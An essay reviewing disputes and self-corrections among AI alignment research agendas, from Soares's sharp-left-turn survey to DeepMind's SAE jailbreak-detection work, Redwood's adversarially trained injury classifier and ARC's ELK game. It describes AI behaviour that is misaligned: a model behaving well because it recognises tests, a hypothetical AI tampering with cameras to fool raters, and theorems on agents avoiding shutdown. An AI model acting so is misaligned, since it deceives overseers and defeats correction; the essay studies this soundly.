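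Explanations based on incentives are also hard to test. Christiano and Jacob Hilton, another OpenAI researcher, both left for a small theoretical organisation, and a commenter noted that this was surprising if status and influence had drawn them to OpenAI. Ngo replied that the rewards of staying diminish after a few years. That may be true, but if incentives can explain both staying and leaving, neither choice reveals much about a person's motives. Testing the idea properly would require predicting who would leave, or comparing the beliefs of similar researchers before and after they took different jobs.

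Honest disagreement can produce the same behaviour. Another commenter thought Ngo relied too much on motivated reasoning as an explanation, because researchers start from very different assumptions. Researchers who expect AI systems to do most of the alignment research will see much less harm in making those systems more capable than researchers who expect them to be untrustworthy. Both groups could be sincere about why they took their jobs.

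Even good evidence about researchers' motives doesn't show whether their agenda is sound. Training on human feedback could be valuable even if everyone who developed it wanted money. But a stake in an agenda is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share that stake. In the mindfulness study, the results of trials whose researchers had no allegiance or balanced allegiances undercut the claim of superiority, not the discovery that some researchers had a favourite. Such evidence is harder to get in alignment, where most people who know enough to test an agenda work for an AI company, depend on the same few donors or have an agenda of their own.

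## What public disputes between agendas show

Outside critics usually have a stake of their own, but they publish their criticism, and the people they criticise often answer. Readers can then check what each side wrote. Four questions make these disputes easier to compare:

1. What flaw did the critic allege?
2. Had the agenda's holders already published it?
3. Did they accept it, reject it or say that the critic had misdescribed their work?
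4. What has later evidence shown?

### Soares's survey of rival plans

In the 2022 post mentioned earlier, Soares judged more than a dozen approaches to alignment against a scenario called the "sharp left turn". At the time, Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit best known for agent foundations.

Suppose a company trains an AI system in games and simulations. The system follows instructions, lets people switch it off and answers moral questions well. Then its abilities start to generalise far beyond its training, much as human abilities grew once people could pass on knowledge through culture. Soares expects the abilities to carry over to new situations, but not the good behaviour. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced humans who invented birth control.

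For each plan, Soares asked whether it would help keep a system aimed at a chosen goal through this change. The goal could be as simple as turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define, but Soares thinks nobody knows how to build a powerful system that would reliably keep pursuing even that goal.

By Soares's count, at least nine approaches assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it. He thought two more, including interpretability as researchers then practised it, might make systems slightly safer if someone else solved the main problem. Natural abstractions could help with the main problem if it succeeded far beyond his expectations. A much more ambitious kind of interpretability could perhaps help too. By his count, about three approaches that MIRI supported addressed part of the problem directly.

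Soares gave the best marks mostly to work funded by MIRI, Soares's own organisation. Soares disclosed this, explaining that MIRI funds or offers to fund almost everyone whose work looks likely to help with alignment. The pattern doesn't show whether Soares was biased, because an honest critic would also fund the work they believed in. Soares criticised the MIRI-supported work too, saying that at the previous decade's pace it might take a century to produce enough understanding to align an AI system. Soares had also personally tried to solve the problem for a few years and failed.

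Still, Soares faulted most rival plans for aiming at the wrong problem, while he thought the MIRI-supported plans had the right target but were making too little progress. Researchers can admit that their agenda is moving slowly without doubting its premises. A newer researcher, who hoped to combine interpretability with natural abstractions, replied to the post and also named slowness as the main flaw in their own approach.

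Another reply came from someone who had designed a theoretical agent and could prove that, with one setting high enough, it would not try to kill everyone. The designer shared Soares's doubts about all the other approaches, was even more pessimistic than Soares about natural abstractions, and was baffled that almost nobody discussed the agent. The designer acknowledged that the proof assumed the agent already had the true description of the world among its hypotheses, that nobody could run the agent in its current form, and that training it might take enormously long, but described these as "computer science problems, not philosophy problems".

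Three people are too few to establish a pattern, but each could name serious flaws in work they favoured and regarded those flaws as obstacles to overcome. If that is typical, researchers may differ from their critics more in how much weight they give a flaw than in whether they have noticed it.

### Work with a different aim

One of the plans was Truthful AI, a proposal to develop AI systems that avoid stating falsehoods, along with institutions to check that they do. Soares objected that it did not explain how to make a system truthful or keep it truthful after a sharp left turn, and that truth is a harder target than diamond.

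A co-author answered that Truthful AI was never meant to solve the hard part of alignment. The co-author said it might help society handle hard problems later and might interest talented people who would not otherwise think about alignment. The co-author accepted that Soares could complain about the choice of problem, but not that the authors had missed the point. The co-author thought the hard part was still too unclear to attack directly, and that work started too early might prove irrelevant.

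The main author of the paper's appendix on alignment replied separately, quoting its statement that work on truthfulness would probably run into many of the difficulties that alignment researchers had already identified. The paper had therefore acknowledged the flaw, at least in general terms, before Soares pointed it out. But the same passage said that truthfulness "might provide a solution outright", so Soares had some grounds for treating it as a possible solution, even if the authors mainly had other uses in mind.

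Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, has a closer connection to the sharp left turn. Soares described a plan to train a second system, the reporter, alongside the main one to report what the main one knows. If the main system gained new abilities from some source other than training, its developers might be unable to correct it through training. It might also develop concepts that the reporter could not translate. Soares compared this to scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. A tool that decoded vision well in early primates would be of little use for decoding a descendant's thoughts about topology. A reporter that did keep up would itself be a very capable system, and its developers would need a way to keep it honest too.

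A researcher on the ELK project thought the description was inaccurate. The project aimed only for honest answers to a narrow set of questions about an action's consequences, and the team had already written about why that might be enough. It did not rely on asking a system whether it was being deceptive, because the system might not know. In this researcher's view, ELK was meant to help people specify the right objective, whereas the sharp left turn was about whether a system would adopt the objective its developers specified.

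That reply corrects Soares about the project's purpose but does not answer his whole objection. People would need honest answers from the reporter when the system was most capable, and the reporter could not give them if it could no longer follow the system's concepts.

### Whether the hard part is real

Soares criticised Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo together by inventing a conversation with someone who shared their technical intuitions. This person planned to train the system with these problems in mind and hope for the best.

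Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, agreed that the plans he considered did not engage much with a sharp left turn. He was trying to solve alignment in the situations he expected, and he thought this one was unlikely. He would have summarised his plan as giving overseers as much power as possible to detect problems in what a system does and how it reasons.

Shah also tried to locate the crux, the belief that would change someone's conclusion if it proved false. He understood Soares to believe that almost any general AI system would organise its abilities in the same way, unless its builders understood intelligence very deeply. Shah agreed that his own methods would probably not help much if that was right. But if abilities could be organised in several ways, stronger oversight during training might produce a safer arrangement.

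Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of about 20%. He had recently made an outside critic's case against his own position in a similar post, which listed research directions and reasons to expect each to fail if alignment turned out to be hard. He added that he understood why Soares was worried and wondered only why Soares was so confident.

Both answers reject a premise that Soares relies on, but they don't fully answer his second complaint, about how the field divides its effort. Soares thought alignment was only "normally hard" and that hardly anyone was working on the central problem. Even a field that shared Ngo's estimate would want a good number of people to prepare for a fatal scenario with a 20% chance of happening, unless nobody could do anything useful yet.

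Much of the argument over likelihood was about the comparison with evolution. Shah found it unconvincing because nobody was trying to make humans care about having descendants as they evolved, whereas developers can look for bad goals during training and correct them. Another commenter noted that modern people still tell stories, make friends and enjoy food, as their distant ancestors did, so their behaviour has carried over fairly well to a very different environment, even though they don't pursue what evolution selected for. Developers can also choose a system's training environment. The commenter concluded only that the analogy is weaker evidence for a sharp left turn than Soares thought, not that everything would be fine.

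### Christiano on vague problems

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which proposed ELK. Most of his reply dealt with Soares's remarks on ELK, but he began with method, which he thought was more central to the disagreement. Christiano thinks researchers should work on the hardest problems they can understand concretely, even if they suspect others will appear later, and that they shouldn't give up on an approach until they can see fairly precisely where it gets stuck. He felt Soares relied too much on a rough intuition about which part was hard.

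John Wentworth objected that this assumed away the hardest step. If the challenge is to turn a vague problem into a precise one, people who work only on problems that are already precise will never reach it. Christiano answered that a problem could be concrete without being formal. A researcher should be able to give examples of the difficulty, show how it defeats particular approaches, and change their mind if the examples don't hold up. Wentworth said he basically accepted this, one of the few times anyone in the discussion visibly changed position.

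Wentworth had also written that similar obstacles usually recur, and fairly quickly. Christiano didn't yet see the sharp left turn as such an obstacle. He would have been more persuaded if researchers had first looked at a range of plausible approaches, become convinced that these would fail, and only then proposed the sharp left turn as the common cause.

Another commenter suggested that the two sides were mirror images, with Christiano asking for concrete problems and Soares for concrete solutions. Christiano disagreed, saying that ARC was writing down algorithms and then looking for concrete cases in which they would do the wrong thing, and that he spent much of his time looking for the best arguments that ARC's plans would fail.

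This is evidence against the simple explanation that researchers leave it to outsiders to find flaws in their agendas. But Christiano was describing his own habits, and researchers can only find the kinds of failure they think to look for. If Wentworth's original worry was right, ARC could search diligently and still miss a problem that nobody can yet state clearly. A judge deciding which alleged flaws are real would have trouble with the sharp left turn for the same reason.

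One commenter changed their view of what belonged to alignment. They had always treated the sharp left turn as a question about how capable a training process is, so they hadn't thought much about it. On reflection, they thought it might be well worth alignment researchers' time, though they doubted it was the only hard part.

### What has happened since 2022

Later evidence has not settled whether a sharp left turn is likely. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for Anthropic staff, describes most large language models of its time as "pretty well aligned", with some issues. Shah's side can cite that as encouraging. But Soares had already written in 2022 that good answers to moral questions would be little evidence either way, because he also expected good behaviour before the turn.

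Soares deserves credit for saying so beforehand. But he acknowledged that it made his view awkward to test, since people who doubted it might go on doubting it until it was too late. He said he could change his mind if he gained a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if he saw systems pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, though he expected to recognise those levels only when he saw them. A commenter proposed a more definite test, asking whether Soares would update if a model's ability to learn from the text in its prompt improved smoothly as models grew.

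Soares's premise that AI systems would gain many of their abilities outside the training process now looks more plausible. A later commenter pointed out that language models can now save knowledge, strategies and code for later use. This weakens any plan that depends on correcting a system only through training. It doesn't show that a system's goals would go wrong as it gains abilities this way, and developers may find saved notes easier to inspect than changes inside a network.

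Shah hadn't changed his mind much by December 2025, when he told Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely. He saw some risk when AI systems become powerful enough to take over. But he expected people to see problems coming, and thought they could already work on underlying challenges such as interpretability and overseeing superhuman systems. Wiblin and Shah also discussed why success in aligning today's models isn't strong evidence about superhuman ones.

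*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, presents both sides, and its author ends up mostly pessimistic. The review traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people will supervise AI systems. If that explanation is right, Soares and Shah could each be correct about a different kind of system, and the outcome would depend partly on how companies deploy them.

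Soares may have been too quick to dismiss the political agreements that Andrew Critch favoured among the groups building advanced AI. He replied to Critch that the chance for companies to agree among themselves had passed in about 2015. A later commenter thought events had since moved considerably in Critch's favour, but still expected the strategy to be more likely to fail than succeed.

### What misdescription costs

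Soares wrote most of the post as conversations with imaginary versions of researchers, and warned that these might misrepresent the real people. He had shown a few to the people concerned, but that took so long that he published the rest without asking. He had an imaginary Ryan Greenblatt speak for ELK because Christiano had been on vacation when Soares last tried to understand the project.

Zack Davis, a frequent writer on LessWrong, was glad that the post existed but would have been embarrassed to publish it. Soares had measured himself against the "ideological Turing test", which a critic passes by explaining a view so well that its supporters take the critic for one of them. Davis thought critics didn't need to pass it if they quoted what people had published and argued with the quotations. If a critic can't produce a quotation, readers can't tell whether the critic is arguing with a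 stereotype.

The one section that used quotations still had the problem. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman worked on concept extrapolation, which aims to make an AI system's goals adjust correctly as its model of the world becomes more detailed. In their test case, a system learns from pictures of faces with matching words written on them, so the labels could refer to either the expression or the word. When the system is shown a smiling face with "SAD" written across it, it should detect the ambiguity and consider both interpretations.

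After reading Armstrong's posts and exchanging emails with both researchers, Soares mainly understood that they hoped to get image classifiers to ask people about unclear cases. Armstrong apologised for having "again failed to communicate". Asking people was a minor part of the method that he had repeatedly tried to play down. Soares may have read carelessly, or Armstrong may have explained the idea badly, as he suggested. Either way, the criticism applied mostly to a feature that the method's proponents did not consider important.

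Wentworth made a smaller correction. Soares had imagined a conversation in which Wentworth disappointed him by admitting that he spent most of his time on a description of human values. Wentworth replied that he had never spent much time on that and was mostly studying how AI systems represent abstractions. The mistake made his work look further from Soares's hard problem than it was.

Because Soares had invited people to make these corrections in the comments, they took little of his time and more of the agenda holders'. Not every reader saw them. Soares published the post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where the ELK researcher's correction did not appear among the 13 comments. Repeated misdescription can also affect what a field works on. One commenter, in what they called a rant, suspected that years of misrepresenting Eric Drexler's ideas had made alignment harder. Drexler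 proposes building many specialised AI services instead of a single general agent.

Misdescribing an agenda also gives its supporters an easy reason to dismiss the whole critique. Someone already inclined to check unwelcome arguments strictly will find the mistake first and may stop reading there. But supporters can complain of misdescription whenever they dislike a criticism, so the complaint needs checking too. In the ELK dispute the complaint was justified, though correcting the description did not resolve the worry about untranslatable concepts.

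A LessWrong moderator who featured the post argued that if everyone politely left everyone else's agenda alone, many people could waste a lot of time with nothing to make them reconsider. Oliver Habryka praised it as a rare serious attempt to engage with other people's research. He also raised the worry mentioned earlier, that salaries give researchers a reason to think well of their own work. That may be true in general, but the replies to Soares offer limited support for it, since several of the researchers readily agreed that their work would not solve the problem he described.

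### Three shorter disputes

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, published *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He doubted that a team of well-behaved assistants would necessarily behave well as a whole, or that such a team could make real discoveries by splitting a question into small pieces. He also expected that models trained to imitate people would imitate them imperfectly, in ways that could be dangerous.

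Yudkowsky included Christiano's replies in the post. Christiano's hope for the team rested more on the absence of pressure towards bad behaviour than on each member behaving well. He thought experiments could settle whether splitting questions works. On imperfect imitation, he had published a post a few months earlier about ways to limit a model's worst behaviour, though he did not claim that any were ready. He had already lost faith in one idea that Yudkowsky attacked, which was to train many models and use their disagreements to catch the bad ones.

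Researchers still haven't tested amplification on questions that people can't check by other means. Bowkis and colleagues, some of whom work on scalable oversight themselves, later raised doubts about combining pieces of evidence that share errors. Their doubts resemble Yudkowsky's first objection, since in both cases the whole may be unsound even if each piece is sound.

In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner summarised the main claims of Wentworth's agenda and wrote out proofs for several of its results before criticising it. They concluded that the theorems fell well short of establishing the central conjecture, and that the agenda needed more experiments and more precise writing.

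Wentworth had not claimed otherwise. In his reply to Soares the year before, he said he wanted claims he could test on many existing systems, as well as theorems showing that those claims would extend to new ones. Chan, Lang and Jenner were largely measuring the agenda against its own goals, and their work showed how far it was from meeting them. Wentworth has since published further theorems with David Lorell that allow for approximation. It is still unknown whether AI systems share human concepts for something as complicated as values.

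Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticised a more popular agenda in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that large networks are too complex to reduce to simple mechanisms, and that years of effort had produced little of practical use. They preferred to study broad patterns of activity across the network, an approach Hendrycks had helped develop.

Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, made part of this case himself the same month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, though he still thought interpretability was worth having as one safeguard among several. His team had already moved away from sparse autoencoders, one of the field's leading tools, after disappointing results. It has since focused more on practical uses than on complete reverse-engineering.

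Soares supported interpretability but had criticised researchers for aiming too low, at targets they could reach without understanding a mind well enough to redirect it. Hendrycks and Hiscott thought that aiming for that level of understanding was a mistake. All the critics saw that the existing tools fell short, but an interpretability researcher could not have satisfied both criticisms.

### Missed flaws and rejected premises

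| Agenda (critic) | Alleged flaw | Had holders published it? | Holders' response | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful AI (Soares) | Truthfulness may not survive a jump in ability | Yes, in general terms | Never meant as a full plan | No direct test |
| ELK (Soares) | The reporter may lose track of the system's concepts | Partly | Misdescribed; aimed at another problem | No direct test |
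| Concept extrapolation (Soares) | Asking people about unclear cases won't control a powerful system | They had played this feature down | Misdescribed | No direct test |
| Stronger oversight (Soares) | Doesn't prepare for a sharp left turn | Ngo had, in a similar post | Accepted the omission, doubted the scenario | Disputed |
| Amplification (Yudkowsky) | Safe pieces may not make a safe whole; imitation is imperfect | Partly | Rejected some points, left others to experiment | Similar doubts among oversight researchers |
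| Natural abstractions (Chan, Lang and Jenner) | Theorems fall short of the conjecture | Largely | Continued work on theorems | Better theorems, conjecture still open |
| Interpretability (Hendrycks and Hiscott) | Networks are too complex to reverse-engineer fully | Partly | Conceded limits, defended usefulness | One leading team has shifted towards practical uses |

In most of these disputes, the holders had already written about the flaw or something close to it. Such flaws add equally to the critics' total and the holders' total, so they don't change the critique gap. Chan, Lang and Jenner made the clearest outside contribution by showing in detail where the proofs stopped. Soares mostly challenged premises that holders had adopted knowingly, such as Shah's expectation that problems will become visible in time to fix them.

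Shah's premise might be wrong even though he adopted it knowingly. But a better search for flaws would not have revealed the premise to him, because he already knew his plans depended on it. To change his mind, Soares would have needed new evidence or a better argument that the scenario was likely.

These seven cases are well known because prominent people argued at length and neither side gave way, so they aren't a random sample. If a critic finds a clear mistake and the agenda's holder quickly fixes it, the exchange is short and few people remember it. Holders who had no good answer may also have stayed silent. In both kinds of case, an outsider would have found something the holder had missed, so famous disputes probably make outside critics look less useful than they are.

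## When researchers correct or abandon their own agenda

Some researchers have published descriptions of serious flaws in their own work, and a few have dropped the work as a result. They often explain what changed their minds and whether an outsider had pointed out the same flaws earlier.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and people can rarely interpret a single number on its own. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites each list as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a much larger dictionary. Researchers train it to rebuild the original list as accurately as possible from those few latents, and hope that each latent will match a recognisable concept.

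In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were studying how SAEs work and scaling them to larger models. The team judged its SAEs mainly by how accurately they rebuilt the model's activations. But nobody knows which concepts a model uses, so a better score did not necessarily mean a better understanding of the model.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, all members of that team, reported a more practical test. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard safety problems, they should already help with a task that people outside interpretability care about. They chose the task of detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. Some prompts included jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, drawn from different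 datasets and using different jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The SAE detectors did the same with one or a few latents. The team expected them to outperform the probe on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

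The team scored detectors by their chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could reliably separate even the training prompts. Detectors using about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team also trained an ordinary probe on activations that the SAE had reconstructed. It scored only 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the SAE was discarding useful information.

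The first results disappointed the researchers, who suspected that the comparison was unfair because their SAEs had not been trained on real chat conversations. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. This looks like selective scrutiny, since the researchers might not have checked a welcome result so carefully. But it makes the negative result more convincing, because they wanted a different answer and tried to overturn this one without success.

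The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. One latent responded to question marks, which showed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a detector could have told the prompts apart just by looking for questions. The team removed this pattern and others like it, which probably helped the linear probe too.

A parallel study by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached similar conclusions on many more datasets. SAEs looked promising for several purposes, including spotting flaws in datasets, until the researchers found that simple methods did about as well. The two studies were not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, co-wrote both. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers wrote, "We really wanted SAEs to win!" They described how good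 results for SAEs repeatedly fooled them at first, then vanished when they looked harder for a strong baseline. They had kept looking for errors in results they liked, which people in the experiments on selective scrutiny often failed to do.

Smith and colleagues would not have changed course because of one task, but other groups had also reported poor results with SAEs, both in removing knowledge from models and in steering their behaviour, and there were few clear successes. The team cut back its research on SAEs and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. It kept them as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour. It also said it was unsure whether even a perfect SAE should have beaten the probe, because harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts.

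### The wider change of direction

In December 2025 the team also gave up its larger goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team made "significant tactical errors" with SAEs and would have learned much faster by testing them on concrete tasks from the start. The team now recommends choosing a task with a measurable result and a clear link to safety, then trying the simplest methods first.

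Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supported this advice with an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not misbehaved in some of Anthropic's tests, partly because it could tell it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a pattern of activations linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. A year earlier, the DeepMind team would have expected SAEs to do better than this simple subtraction, but they did not.

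The team thanked Rohin Shah for having been right well before it was, and named nine others who had already made many of the same points. Shah was hardly an outsider, since he worked at the same company and was an author of the March report. Dan Hendrycks, who was more of an outsider, commented that he had left interpretability off a list of important safety problems in 2021, and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He also wrote that "Most people pivot quietly" and thanked Nanda for writing openly about the change.

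Some researchers still defend SAEs. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that SAEs had a slight advantage over linear probes at detecting attempts to misuse biology. They recorded each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread out. The DeepMind team found little benefit from this, perhaps because its model gathered the evidence at the end of the user's message. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that a more elaborate probe could remove this kind of advantage.

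A stronger defence of SAEs is that detecting a known problem is the wrong test, because an SAE may turn up something nobody thought of, whereas researchers can train a probe only once they know what to look for. Researchers have used SAEs to uncover a hidden goal that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. The DeepMind team agrees that SAEs are good at this kind of discovery, so the remaining disagreement is about how much effort it deserves.

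The team's new standard also has critics. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that judging interpretability against simple baselines favors work that beats those baselines, whether or not it helps anyone understand a model. Richard Ngo objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, and that demanding a path to impact steers researchers away from such discoveries. The team agreed that this might be true, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven research to do. If Ngo is right, the team may have found a real flaw in one tool but drawn too broad a lesson from it.

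### MIRI's secret research programme

MIRI abandoned a research programme that outsiders had hardly seen. In 2017, MIRI began looking for a way to build AI systems that could be aligned without the usual training methods of machine learning, and it kept most of the work private. At the end of 2019 it still reported steady progress, though it was disappointed with the concrete results.

A year later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. They stopped partly because they were moving too slowly for a field that, in their view, had to finish its work before someone built a dangerously capable system.

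MIRI had nothing to replace the programme with. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the old ideas or explored new ones. After the programme failed, MIRI's leaders were no more hopeful about other people's agendas than before, though their doubts may have been justified.

The admission cost MIRI money because it postponed its usual fundraiser until it had firmer plans, but the loss was smaller because donors had already given it about $6.4 million that year. MIRI took roughly three more years to settle on those plans. In 2024 it explained that it had made policy and public communication its priorities the year before, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time unless governments slowed AI down. One staff member dissented, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best.

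MIRI had reversed course before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment.

MIRI's case is good evidence that researchers can abandon work they believed in without an outside critic forcing them to. It is much weaker evidence of how well they find flaws, because Soares could not say what the flaw was. MIRI also continued some of its older work on agent foundations, so it abandoned one programme rather than its whole view of the problem.

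### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research corrected itself much faster, and with more help from readers. In 2022 it reported on a project to make a language model continue stories without injuring any of the characters. A second model, the classifier, read each continuation and blocked it if it seemed to describe an injury. Redwood paid people to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss, then trained the classifier on them. This method, called adversarial training, was meant to produce a filter so reliable that nobody could find a failure.

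The first report was upbeat. The classifier let through an injury in only about 0.002% of ordinary cases, compared with 2.5% in the original stories, and one reader congratulated Redwood on cutting failures a thousandfold. But nearly all of that improvement came from setting the classifier to reject anything doubtful. With that setting, the rate was already about 0.003% before any adversarial training, and the difference was within the margin of error. For people deliberately looking for failures, adversarial training only raised the time needed to find one from 13 minutes to 26.

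A commenter noticed this and asked whether the project had worked at all. One of the researchers replied that they had hoped for more, but still thought the classifier was quite robust. Another commenter questioned Redwood's claim that its search tools found failures with about a thousandth of the effort. That figure compared using the tools with checking random examples, when the fair comparison was with people searching without the tools. One of the researchers had guessed that the tools made the search about ten times faster. When Redwood ran the fair comparison, the tools only doubled the speed, at least for the mild failures that its contractors were finding.

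Redwood's other follow-up tests went badly. A researcher spent about 40 minutes constructing a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier assigned it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury. Later the same year, Redwood published a second account, which said that the first had been too positive and that Redwood regretted giving a misleading impression. It also added a warning to the original post.

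Redwood corrected its claims about the project but kept the agenda. It still considered adversarial training one of the most promising approaches, and moved to simpler tasks it could check automatically. It argued that the project wasn't a proper negative result, because mistakes in the training process could explain the failure. That may well be true, but researchers could say the same after almost any failed experiment, so the explanation alone doesn't show whether Redwood was being careful or protecting its agenda.

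### Turner's power-seeking theorems

Alex Turner found a flaw in his own work, though not in the mathematics. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that in many simple environments, the best strategy for most possible goals is to keep options open.

*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal account of the theory, explains it with a small game. An agent can take some candy, which ends the game, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. If each outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1, each is equally likely to be the best. Waiting keeps two of the three available, so for two-thirds of possible reward functions, an agent that cares enough about the future should wait. Turner measured power by how well an agent can do on average across many goals. The best of *n* random rewards averages *n*/(*n* + 1),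 so an agent with one option expects 1/2 and an agent with three expects 3/4. Being switched off leaves an agent with only one outcome, so for most goals the best strategy is to avoid shutdown.

In May 2023, about a year and a half after the paper appeared, Turner added a note to the informal account. He still thought it was beautiful and correct in its narrow claims, but he called it "practically irrelevant to alignment" and warned that it could harm readers' intuitions. The theorems describe agents that pursue a reward perfectly, but Turner had come to think that in real training, reward adjusts a network's behaviour without necessarily becoming the network's goal.

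Ngo had told Turner much earlier that thinking about optimal strategies was misguided, because the best possible strategy in the real world would be impossibly complex and unlike anything a trained system does. Turner replied that every theory has to start with a simplified case. Ngo answered that some simplifications describe a different thing. Turner later returned to the exchange and said that Ngo had been right, and that not listening had been "a serious error" that made his work much less useful.

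By then Turner was more excited about shard theory, an account of how training shapes a system's values. He had also extended the theorems to agents that are far from optimal, and thought this version had some chance of applying to real systems. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, an outside critique by the philosopher David Thorstad, came out in November 2024, after Turner's own critique. It argues that the theorems don't establish the kind of power-seeking that arguments for catastrophic risk require.

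### What made correction possible

| Case | What exposed the flaw | Time before correction | Had others said it earlier? | Where the researchers went next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's SAEs | A simple baseline on a practical task | Over a year | Yes, in part | Other interpretability work |
| MIRI's 2017 programme | Slow progress against an expected deadline | More than three years | Could hardly have, as the work was private | Nothing definite until 2023 |
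| Redwood's classifier | Readers' comments and follow-up tests | Months | Yes, in comments on the first report | Simpler tasks in the same agenda |
| Turner's theorems | A new view of what reward does in training | About a year and a half after the paper | Yes, Ngo | Shard theory |

Redwood and DeepMind had measurements that could give unfavorable results. Redwood was the quickest of the four to correct itself, and its claims were about an experiment it could extend within weeks. Turner could not have found his mistake by rechecking the proofs. He had to change his mind about what they applied to, which took longer even though Ngo had already made the argument. Many disputes between alignment agendas are about such assumptions, so corrections as fast as Redwood's are probably unusual.

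Having other work to move to may also have helped these researchers change course. Turner had a new theory he liked better, and the DeepMind researchers could use most of their skills on other projects. They also said that Google gave them a lot of freedom, so their jobs presumably didn't depend on SAEs. MIRI changed course without an alternative, so having one isn't strictly necessary, but four cases are too few to show how much it matters.

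Readers also gave Redwood and MIRI some credit for changing their minds in public. They praised Redwood for not trying to present its results in the best light, and MIRI for its humility when it put policy and communications ahead of research. A researcher who expects that reaction has less to fear from admitting a mistake, at least on these forums, though a grant committee might react differently.

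The examples from 2026 are less complete. Irving co-wrote a paper on the weaknesses of debate, but it still describes scalable oversight as a leading candidate. Ngo's admissions about his time at OpenAI came several years after the decisions they concern.

These cases are evidence against the strongest version of the claim that researchers don't respond to flaws in their own agendas. They are weaker evidence that researchers find those flaws first, because in three of the four main cases somebody else had already made at least part of the criticism. The researchers often contributed by testing the criticism properly, as DeepMind and Redwood did, and they were better placed than most critics to run those tests.

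### Corrections that leave no record

If Hendrycks is right that most people change direction quietly, these four cases are a small and unusual sample. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* noted in February 2025 that researchers had published few negative results about SAEs. Perhaps researchers had rarely tried SAEs on practical tasks, or perhaps they had tried, failed and moved on. Even the DeepMind team published its results only as informal notes, because it did not think they would make a good paper.

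Suppose 40 researchers each work on an agenda with a fatal flaw. Ten find the flaw and publish a correction, ten find it and quietly move to other work, and 20 never notice it. There would still be ten published corrections if 200 researchers had never noticed, so we can't tell from the number of corrections how often researchers miss fatal flaws.

Researchers can also abandon an agenda that would have worked. MIRI published so little of its 2017 programme that outsiders can't judge whether it stopped too late, too early or at the right time.

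## Searching for counterexamples to one's own proposal

Researchers at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) try to find their mistakes on paper first, whereas Redwood and Google DeepMind found theirs after building and testing something. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents ARC's counterexample method as a game. A builder proposes a way to train an AI system, a breaker describes a possible world in which that training goes wrong, and the builder revises the proposal.

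Unlike many holders of a proposal, the breaker has a reason to look for its flaws. Such a reason helped students in the card puzzle, but nobody has measured whether playing the breaker similarly helps alignment researchers. ARC has published many rounds of the game, though, so outsiders can see which flaws it exposes.

### The guarded diamond

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor receives the camera footage so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan with the highest-rated video. Most plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so the system might choose one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera so that the video still looks fine.

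The predictor could hardly foresee that video without representing the tampering in some form. ARC wants to extract this latent knowledge by training a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI system runs the building and people can tell exactly what happened. The builder hopes the reporter will keep answering honestly when people can no longer tell.

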